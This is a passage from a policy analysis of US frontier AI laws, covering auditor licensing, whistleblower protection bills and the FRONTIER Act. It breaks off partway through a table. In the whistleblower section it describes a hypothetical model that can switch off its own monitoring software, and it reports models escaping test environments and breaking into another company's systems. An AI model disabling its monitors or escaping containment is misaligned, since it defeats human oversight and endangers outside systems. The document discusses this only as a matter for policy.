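Licensing keeps out auditors who are incompetent or too close to the industry only if the government can identify them. It may also leave developers with few auditors to choose from. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify under SB 813. Having so few auditors would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one, but the government would also struggle to punish a bad auditor, because revoking its license could leave nobody to do the audits.

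The conflict-of-interest rules in Illinois and California both prohibit paying an auditor based on the audit's result. A developer therefore can't offer a bonus for a clean report, but it can still replace an auditor the next year after an unfavorable one. Appointing each auditor for several years, or having the state assign auditors, would address this better. SB 315 also leaves "financial interest" undefined, so it is unclear whether an auditor may sell consulting services to the same developer, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron.

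An Anthropic policy framework quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went further by proposing government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they would not depend on any one developer for money.

Another remedy is for auditors to send their findings to the government and the developer at the same time. Under SB 315, the developer receives the report first and passes on a redacted copy within 30 days. Under the July 2025 draft of SB 53, the auditor would have sent a summary directly to the Attorney General. Direct reporting makes it harder for a developer to hide a bad result by redacting it, though the auditor and developer could still negotiate over a draft.

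Revocation depends on the same information. California's new law lets the agency suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest or misrepresentations in its audit reports. But each IVO's required annual report covers its methods and funding, not its audit results, so the agency probably won't find a lenient auditor until there is a complaint or a visible failure. Illinois does not license auditors, so it has no license to revoke.

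These remedies can be in separate bills from the safety framework. A state could require audits first and add licensing later, but until then developers would choose their auditors with little supervision.

### The White House accord

Six companies have promised to hire auditors without any law requiring it. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed a White House accord in September 2026 and agreed on 3 December to dates for implementing it. By 31 December, they would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date.

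The accord's deadline comes much sooner than the Illinois law's first audits, which are more than a year away. The accord also includes Nvidia, which is better known for chips than for frontier models. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that it sets no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it a narrow task, and still meet the deadline.

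Illinois's statute specifies what the auditor must check, which documents it may see, how independent it must be, and what the public will learn, all of which the published commitments leave open. It also applies to every company that meets its thresholds, including those unwilling to sign commitments, and companies cannot withdraw. The accord could not replace the Illinois audits under the provision on equivalent federal rules, because that provision requires the federal text to mandate audits.

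State law may still give the promise some force. From 1 January 2027, Illinois bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, and large developers face fines for violations. A large developer could therefore break the law by falsely claiming to have an independent auditor, though openly missing the deadline would bring embarrassment but no legal penalty.

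## Whistleblower protection as a separate bill

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the practices that worry AI researchers are legal. A company may break no law by training a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or by giving an unreleased model wide access to the company's computers. An employee fired for warning the government about such practices may have no legal remedy.

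A 2024 dispute at OpenAI made this problem widely known. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and threatened to take back the equity of those who refused. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told senators that the agreement also barred employees from revealing that they had signed it, according to SF Public Press. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). The law gave him little protection, and OpenAI backed down because of press coverage.

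In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected that confidentiality agreements kept them silent and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the dangers that worried them were still legal.

Some laws protect people who report dangers that aren't illegal, but few cover AI companies. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but only by government employees. The CITP Blog's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has also passed laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy and airlines. Most state laws protect only reports of violations. New York's is an exception,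 so legislators gave up less than it seems when they dropped employee protection from the RAISE Act.

### Senator Grassley's bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill deals only with AI whistleblowers and would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no computing or revenue threshold and would apply to almost any business that pays people for work, so it would cover a hospital technician who reports dangerous diagnostic software as well as a researcher at OpenAI.

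Workers could report three things:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology

The bill protects a worker who is mistaken, as long as the belief was reasonable. Workers may report to regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, members of Congress, or people inside the company who supervise them or have authority to fix the problem. The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public.

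A worker who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary had not decided the case within 180 days. A worker who won would get their job back, twice the back pay owed, with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Employers could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

The bill would have helped Kokotajlo only partly. He could have signed OpenAI's agreement, kept his equity and still reported dangers to Congress, because the agreement could not have waived that right. But he would have had no protection for warning the public. The bill also might not have stopped OpenAI from taking his equity when he refused to sign, because it bans retaliation for making a report, and refusing to sign is not a report.

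The most detailed criticism comes from supporters. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a worker would have to show both that a danger exists and that the company responded inadequately, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief on both points. But the wording also creates a problem for a worker who reports a danger as soon as they find it. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it is unclear what failure the worker is reporting.

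Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps:

- **Outside evaluators.** A researcher at an independent testing organization works for that organization and not for the AI company whose model it tests. The bill would not protect the researcher from retaliation by the AI company.
- **Equity.** The bill doubles "back pay" but does not mention shares. According to self-reported figures, engineers at Anthropic have a median total pay of about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity.
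- **Visas.** Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them. Losing a job may therefore mean leaving the country long before a court orders the company to take them back.
- **State law.** The bill covers violations of federal law only, although California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not.

The bill has support from both parties. BillTrack50 lists three Republican and four Democratic sponsors in the Senate, and Senator Coons's office (2025) announced a House version from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the committee responsible for the bill to support it.

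That committee had apparently taken no action on the bill by July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### How it compares with SB 53 and the House draft

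California's SB 53 protects fewer people than Grassley's bill and sets a higher threshold for protecting reports of danger. The Great American AI Act, a draft Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, copies most of Grassley's text but leaves out its main innovation.

| Subject | Grassley's bill | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Almost any business | Frontier developers | Almost any business |
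| People protected | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Legal dangers | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Not clearly covered |
| Violations | Federal law related to AI | SB 53's own transparency chapter | Federal law related to AI |
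| Security lapses | Covered separately | Only as a danger or violation | Only as a violation |
| Outside recipients | Regulators, law enforcement, Attorney General, Congress | California's Attorney General, federal authorities | Regulators, law enforcement, Attorney General, Congress |
| Internal channel | Not required | Large developers must run an anonymous one | Not required |
| Contracts | Cannot waive the worker's rights | Developer may not make or enforce one that prevents a protected report | Cannot waive the worker's rights |
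| Specified remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Temporary court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

SB 53 protects whistleblowers better than Grassley's bill in some respects. Its text, as AGORA reproduces it, bans contracts that prevent protected reports, whereas Grassley's bill only makes such contracts unenforceable against the worker. An employee who does not know that a contract is unenforceable may still obey it. SB 53 also lets a court protect an employee while the case is pending, and requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights.

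It requires large developers to send monthly updates on the investigation to an employee who reports through the anonymous internal channel. They must also share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the employee has accused. Grassley's bill would bar companies from punishing employees for internal reports but would not require companies to act on those reports.

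The main weakness of SB 53 is its definition of a covered employee. Earlier drafts protected all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to SF Public Press, but legislators narrowed the definition between 2 and 5 September 2025. The law protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not mention former employees, although several signers of the 2024 letter had already left their companies.

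Some of the people excluded by SB 53's narrow definition are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly preserves. That law protects other employees who report a developer for violating SB 53. It does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, so the narrow definition matters most for those.

SB 53 protects employees who report a danger from a catastrophic risk before anyone has been hurt, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk. SF Public Press also misread the law when it reported that employees are usually protected only after a danger has caused injury or death. Most types of "critical safety incident" do involve actual harm, but the law uses that term to define which employees it covers, not what they may report. When the newspaper asked Senator Wiener whether the law covered reports made before any harm, he said he thought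 it covered reports "before or after".

Critics have a better case against the size of the harm that SB 53 requires. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a group that had supported an early draft, said employees would need "a crystal ball" to show that a problem would cause so much damage, but they need only reasonable cause to believe it. Still, a danger that threatened 30 lives would fall below the law's threshold of 50, while Grassley's bill sets no minimum number. An employee may also find it hard to estimate whether an accident would injure 30 people or 60.

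In the Great American AI Act draft, an "AI violation" means only a violation of federal law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, largely admires the draft but calls its lack of effective whistleblower protection "a serious defect". He argues that the draft's whistleblower section would add little because state laws already protect people who report violations. Obernolte sponsors both the draft and the House version of Grassley's bill, so he had a broader text available.

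The draft may protect more than Bullock acknowledges. It also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for government employees, one of which protects reports of substantial and specific dangers. A worker could argue that this reference extends the same protection to employees of private companies. But those paragraphs concern federal employees, and the sponsors do not seem to have intended such a large change. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Representative Obernolte's office describes the section as protecting people who report "a violation of federal AI law". Employees should not have to risk their careers on how a court might read a cross-reference.

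According to Bullock, Trahan's office indicated it might fix the problem. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has no whistleblower section.

### An engineer reports a legal danger

Suppose a large Californian developer called Elm lets an unreleased model run experiments on the company's computers. An engineer who maintains those computers discovers that the model can turn off the software that monitors it. She tells her manager, who arranges a weekly review of the logs and lets the experiments continue. Elm has broken no law, and its safety framework does not address the situation. The engineer believes the model could escape and attack other companies' systems, so she tells a federal agency, and Elm fires her.

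Her fear is realistic. Sayidali and colleagues report that by August 2026, an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached Hugging Face's systems.

Grassley's bill would probably protect her. Elm would argue the weekly review was an appropriate response, but she could win by showing that she reasonably believed it was inadequate. Her case would be weaker if she had gone to the agency without telling her manager, because Elm could say it never had a chance to respond.

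SB 53 would probably not protect her, because her job is maintaining computers, not managing safety risks. A colleague on Elm's safety team could report the same facts and be protected if they had reasonable cause to think the escape posed a catastrophic risk. The Great American AI Act draft would protect neither of them unless a court accepted the argument about the cross-reference.

The results change if Elm committed in its published framework to always having a person supervise such experiments live. Elm has then violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework. The engineer can report the violation under California's general whistleblower law, even though SB 53's own protection excludes her. The House draft would protect her too, because it would make following the framework a federal duty. Under Grassley's bill, she would still have to rely on the provision about dangers, because the bill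 contains no such duty and does not cover violations of state law.

None of the three texts would protect a whistleblower who posted her findings online. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They acknowledge that this would be new in American law, though the European Union's whistleblower directive has a similar rule.

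### Trade secrets, misuse and breadth

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, the advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, has given the best available account of why the law protects so few people. Gandhi told SF Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic harm and bad publicity they could face if protected insiders revealed proprietary information. If too many people had protection, Gandhi said, more of them might use it "in an unfair way to the companies". Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office would not name who took part in the discussions.

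The worry about trade secrets is reasonable but fairly easy to address. SB 53 protects reports to public authorities and to people inside the company, not leaks to competitors or the press. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government. The objection applies more strongly to Grassley's bill, which lets workers take information to any member of Congress and sets no rules for how the recipient must protect it. Congress could add confidentiality rules without reducing the number of people protected.

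Misuse of these protections is harder to prevent. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor performance could report a danger first and then claim retaliation. Under SB 53, the employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Some companies would probably pay to settle weak claims.

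But without a rule of this kind, few honest employees could win, because the company controls most of the evidence about its motives. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such cases discourage everyone who still works at the company.

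Restricting protection by job is also a poor way to prevent misuse. SB 53 protects a safety researcher with a grudge but not a conscientious engineer outside the safety team. Requiring reasonable cause works better, because protection then depends on the basis for the report.

Supporters of wider coverage add that people in many jobs may notice a danger. Newsom's expert working group recommended protecting contractors as well as employees, and contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to SF Public Press. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, argued that the broadest coverage is best for whistleblowers and the public. Anthropic's 2024 complaint that "contractors" could include food vendors has some merit, but legislators could have protected only contractors with access to a developer's models or safety information.

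### What the protection needs from other laws

Whistleblower protection is the easiest part of a frontier AI bill to pass separately. It needs no computing threshold, safety standard or supply of qualified auditors. Grassley's bill defines its own terms and relies on the Labor Department, which already handles retaliation complaints from other industries. The bill prohibits retaliation, so companies that comply have little to pay for or publish. Lofgren and Eshoo, who opposed SB 1047, said they would support its whistleblower provisions.

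Whistleblower protection is easy to separate from a broader AI safety bill, but that has not made it pass easily. Nearly nineteen months after Grassley introduced a short bipartisan bill, it seems not to have had a committee vote. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the defense bill, which suggests that even a small bill may need to be part of a larger one to get through Congress.

The protection would also achieve less on its own, because federal law contains few duties specific to frontier developers and employees would have few AI-specific violations to report. Grassley's bill partly makes up for this by also covering reports of dangers. If Congress passed only the whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act draft, most of the federal duties whose violations it covers would not exist.

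A safety framework also makes an employee's report easier to prove. The employee can compare what the company promised with what it did, and an official can check the comparison without deciding how dangerous the model is. Without a framework, the employee has to persuade a court that a reasonable person would have seen a substantial and specific danger, on questions where experts disagree.

A whistleblower's report must then reach someone who understands it and has the power to act. Bullock argues that the federal government should start building technical expertise now, because it cannot do so in days or months during an emergency. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock thinks the government was caught by surprise and had to improvise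 with powers designed for other purposes. A whistleblower might have warned officials sooner, but whistleblower protection would not have given those officials more suitable powers.

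## The Great American AI Act and how Congress took it apart

On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. It would impose duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws about how companies develop AI models. The discussion draft was 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its main frontier safety duties as a separate bill.

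### What the draft contained

The draft had 45 sections in four titles. Title I covered frontier AI and included the ban on state laws. It also had less closely related provisions, such as heavier penalties for fraud committed with AI and a study of whether federal agencies press AI companies to restrict speech. Title II, on the workforce, would have funded AI teaching in schools and community colleges. It would also have required employers to estimate what share of the job losses in a mass layoff AI had caused, if AI was a substantial factor.

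Title III would have extended until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Title IV would have given a permanent legal basis to the National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers. It would also have required a review of liquid cooling for data centers.

Obernolte and Trahan defended this breadth in a Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argued that AI would affect workers and students as well as laboratories, and that the rules would survive changes of government only if both parties wrote them.

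Most of the frontier duties came from California's SB 53, but the draft was stricter in several ways. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to happen in a single incident. Fines could reach $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules and choose to receive the confidential reports.

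The largest addition was mandatory audits. Every six months, a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would have checked each large frontier developer's compliance and judged whether its safeguards were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office formerly called the AI Safety Institute, would have licensed these auditors and received their reports. The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI.

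The draft also limited lawsuits against auditors. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed CAISI's rules could not lose such a case. Unlike the first version of California's SB 813, which shielded certified developers, the draft shielded only their auditors. This protection might have persuaded more firms to become auditors, but it would also have removed one of the few penalties for careless work, leaving the loss of a license as the main one.

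### The bargain over state law

Obernolte had supported the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws and spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to Bullock. Trahan wrote that Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, moved her to support the draft.

The text published by Rep. Trahan's office barred states from keeping, passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant a developer's work before deployment: choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws, common-law remedies such as product liability, and laws about activities "upon or after" deployment, including how companies offer or use AI products.

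The draft's ban on state laws was broader than the federal duties offered in exchange. The duties applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the ban covered state laws on any AI model. If a state had written safety rules for a small company training a model to design proteins, the draft would have blocked them without setting federal rules in their place.

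The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. The audit section would have expired at the same time, so the states would have regained their powers just as the federal audits ended. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, presents the time limit as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. Three years is still a long time in this field, given that less than two years passed between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the release of this draft.

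### Who objected, and to what

Technology companies disliked the audits. The trade association NetChoice supported the overall effort and the education provisions, but its policy director told Roll Call that the "aggressive auditing regime" and the data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets. The White House had also been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

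Almost everyone else who objected named the ban on state laws:

- **Labor.** The presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. They called the bill a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense, although it contained new duties for employers who lay people off.
- **Child-safety groups.** Common Sense Media and ParentsTogether Action joined unions, consumer groups and others in signing Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter to congressional leaders. They feared for state laws on chatbots that harm children.
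- **Conservatives.** Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).
- **State legislators.** More than 200 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter of opposition led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reports.
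- **AI safety organizations.** The Alliance for Secure AI liked the focus on catastrophic risk and favored the IVOs, but thought the draft did not justify preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation started running advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state before the draft was out.

House Democrats were the hardest to satisfy because they did not name a provision to change. On the day the draft was released, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) rejected it as inadequate to "the enormity of the moment". Bullock asked which bill would be adequate, since this one was more ambitious than almost anything else members had introduced. The consumer group Public Citizen raised a more practical problem, telling the Washington Examiner that the duties would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.

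The Demand Progress letter made the most direct case for splitting the draft. It accepted that several parts were worthwhile, including the rules for audits and the enforcement powers for state attorneys general, and argued that Congress could pass them "on their own merits, whenever it likes". That argument is too optimistic about the frontier duties, because Obernolte had spent months seeking a bill that preempted state laws and conceded the federal duties to get a Democratic partner. The argument is more plausible for the provisions on schools and research computing, which few people opposed.

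### How far "specifically regulating" reaches

Bullock, a researcher on AI law, considered the draft's frontier safety sections the best federal framework anyone had proposed. He valued the rulemaking powers most. California can do little about a company that publishes a vague safety framework, and he gave the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose framework covers the required subjects only in general terms. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. CAISI could also have written conflict-of-interest rules for auditors, and Bullock doubted Illinois had the capacity to write such rules well.

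He found weaknesses here too. The draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate, so a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might have been free to ignore the result. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also shown little interest in AI safety. Trahan's office indicated that it might fix the enforcement gap.

But Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because its ban on state laws reached well beyond frontier safety. No existing federal statute preempts laws "specifically regulating" a subject, so courts would have no direct precedent. He compared the phrase with two that Congress has used before:

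| Wording | When a state law is preempted |
|---|---|
| "Relating to" a subject | It has a connection with the subject or refers to it |
| "Specifically regulating" a subject | Unsettled; Bullock expects courts to ask whether the law in effect regulates the subject |
| "Expressly regulates" a subject | Its text names the subject and regulates it |

Bullock's prediction relies on how courts have read other federal laws. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the US Supreme Court considered a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The court held that California's ban in effect regulated their operations, even though it applied to sales. Otherwise, the court reasoned, any state could evade the federal law by rewording its rules.

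A state might ban companies from offering minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm, in a law that doesn't mention training. That law would survive a test based only on its text. Under Bullock's reading, a court would ask whether a company could realistically comply without changing how it trains the model. The law would probably stand if age checks and filters were enough, but a court might treat it as regulating development if only retraining worked.

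Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) classifies all core safety work as development. Demand Progress went further, claiming that companies can prevent dangerous behavior only through training, and that almost any rule on how a model behaves could therefore be invalidated. That claim is too broad, because companies also use filters, and some of the laws the letter listed as threatened seem safe. For example, Arkansas requires a self-driving car to be able to cross railroad tracks safely before anyone operates it, which is a condition on use.

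The letter's point about the cost of lawsuits was stronger. A state attorney general with a small budget may drop a case against a large company if the office would first have to spend years arguing about preemption. Vague wording would deter enforcement even if the courts eventually read it narrowly.

The sponsors answered that the ban was narrow. Trahan's office listed the state laws the draft would preserve, including those on the deployment and use of AI, civil rights, workplace protection, privacy and child sexual abuse material. It said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and named only two other laws the draft would preempt. One was California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The other was part of SB 942, which makes companies with more than a million monthly users watermark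 AI-generated images, audio and video.

The text partly supports the sponsors. Its findings describe the target as state regulation "specifically targeting" development, and its exemption for offering and using AI products probably gives states a better argument than California had in the meat case. But the second law on the sponsors' own list weakens their position, because a watermarking rule for products that already have a million users looks like a rule about deployment. If the ban covered part of that law, companies could argue that it also covered other rules for deployed products.

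Bullock thought courts would almost certainly strike down several laws missing from the sponsors' list, including parts of a Texas act that prohibits developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He was unsure about laws like Idaho's on child safety and chatbots. He worried more about laws that states had not yet written. Existing state frontier laws were meant as a foundation, and legislators would probably want stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as models became more dangerous.

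### The case for preempting one issue at a time

Bullock proposed instead that Congress preempt state laws issue by issue. If Congress created federal duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, it could displace state laws on those subjects and leave the rest alone. He called this a very reasonable compromise and thought most AI safety advocates and some other opponents would then support the bill or stay neutral.

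His political reason was that a bill that removes state child-safety laws without adding child-safety duties of its own antagonizes people who don't object to its frontier provisions. His policy reason was that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a broad ban could leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026 long after those rules had become inadequate.

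Issue-by-issue preemption also has a drawback for supporters of regulation, because a narrower ban gives companies and their allies in Congress less reason to accept new duties. The FRONTIER Act limits preemption much as Bullock proposed, yet all six members who had released the broader draft still introduced it together. They included Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who had praised the draft for preventing "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). However, the narrower ban has no expiry date, so opponents of preemption gave up the three-year limit in exchange for a smaller scope.

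### Where the pieces went

On 25 June, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology approved bills covering many of the draft's subjects. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes ten of them. The table matches the draft's main parts to those ten and to other House bills.

| Part of the draft | Separate bill | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis for CAISI | Obernolte's bill on the center | Approved unanimously in committee |
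| National AI Research Resource | Obernolte's bill on the resource | Approved 29–0 in committee |
| AI teaching in schools | Bill on AI literacy programs | Approved in committee, with one member opposed |
| Advanced AI education and training | Two bills on AI education and workforce skills | Approved unanimously in committee |
| Template for documenting AI models | Bill for a voluntary pilot program | Approved unanimously in committee |
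| Access to federal data for training AI | Bill for voluntary guidelines | Approved unanimously in committee |
| Frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced on 23 July and sent to two committees |
| Whistleblower protection | House version of Senator Grassley's broader bill | Introduced in 2025 |
| Layoff notices and labor statistics | Not in the June bills or the FRONTIER Act | None through those bills |
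| Three-year ban on state development laws | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act's narrower ban | As for the FRONTIER Act |

Two more of the June bills, on tracing the origin of digital content and on tracking flaws in AI systems, overlap with tasks the draft would have given to CAISI. The tenth bill, on measuring data centers' energy and water use, has no close counterpart in the draft.

The draft was partly a collection of ideas that could also move separately, so not all of these bills were cut from it. Roll Call wrote that the draft would "combine" the proposals on CAISI and the research resource with preemption and other provisions, and Grassley's whistleblower bill was already a year old. The clearest example of a bill taken from the draft is the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, called a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader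 act.

Eleven AI bills cleared committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If that count includes all the June bills, at least nine of the eleven overlap with the draft. None of the bills in the table appears to have become law by early December 2026.

### Why the sponsors divided it

The sponsors have publicly explained why they wanted a narrow frontier bill better than why they divided the draft. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida praised the FRONTIER Act's "targeted approach" to a handful of companies, and Obernolte stressed its focus on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the draft's frontier duties already applied to only a few companies, so moving the sections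 on schools and layoffs elsewhere did not make those duties more targeted.

Committee jurisdiction is a better explanation. Obernolte had also worked with the California Democrat Ted Lieu on another wide-ranging package, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). When Lieu introduced it in April, the House referred it to seven committees, including Agriculture, the Judiciary, and Ways and Means. The Great American AI Act would probably have gone to many committees too, since it changed criminal fraud law, gave work to the Labor Department and renewed a cybersecurity program. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, went to two committees.

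Jurisdiction also helps explain which pieces moved first. The science committee oversees the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the June bills gave work to those agencies or to CAISI, which is part of NIST. Obernolte sits on that committee and could offer amendments there. He and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, the other committee that received the FRONTIER Act, but neither has a leadership role on it, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes. They therefore could not control when that committee would take up their bill.

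The sponsors probably narrowed the ban on state laws because of opposition from unions, state legislators, safety groups and members of both parties, though they did not give that reason. The number of committees does not explain why they narrowed it.

Splitting the draft made it harder to set a budget for CAISI. The separate CAISI bill would authorize $20 million a year, down from $100 million in the draft. Obernolte said this was too little for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, but he withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the center would need. That depended partly on whether the center would only write voluntary guidelines or also license auditors and read their reports, which would take far more staff. The science committee was setting the budget before Congress had decided between the two.

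## The FRONTIER Act: transparency, audits and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, combines the frontier safety duties of the Great American AI Act draft with a new federal power to stop a model. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. The bill would require developers to publish safety information and report incidents, and the larger ones to hire outside auditors. It would also override state rules on the same subjects.

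### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House text defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Two higher tiers depend on the company's finances over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Parshall's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a review from the Canary Institute for AI Policy, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

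Consider three invented companies that have each trained a frontier model:

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir, which sells access to its models | $30 billion | $50 billion | Very large |
| Ginkgo, a newer company with a few big customers | $300 million | $4 billion | Large |
| Hazel, an open-weight laboratory | $20 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer only |

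Hazel spends nearly as much as Ginkgo, and its models may be just as capable. But a company must meet both tests to enter a higher tier, so Hazel does not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. Hazel's revenue is low partly because it gives its models away, which also makes them harder to control after release.

The bill partly closes a loophole in the June draft, which would have let a well-funded laboratory with no revenue train frontier models without any duties. Parshall praises the bill for closing the loophole, but a laboratory like Hazel would have the basic duties and not the heavier ones.

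The bill lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This is strange because the Under Secretary is also supposed to set thresholds that include every developer whose work presents a catastrophic risk, which could require a lower computing threshold as training methods improve. Parshall would reverse the rule so that the threshold could only go down.

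The definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a mistake. A developer must add its affiliates' revenue and spending to its own, but the bill defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a laboratory directly, so a rich company could argue that its laboratory's tier depends on the laboratory's finances alone.

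### What each tier must do

Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Duties added | When they start |
|---|---|---|
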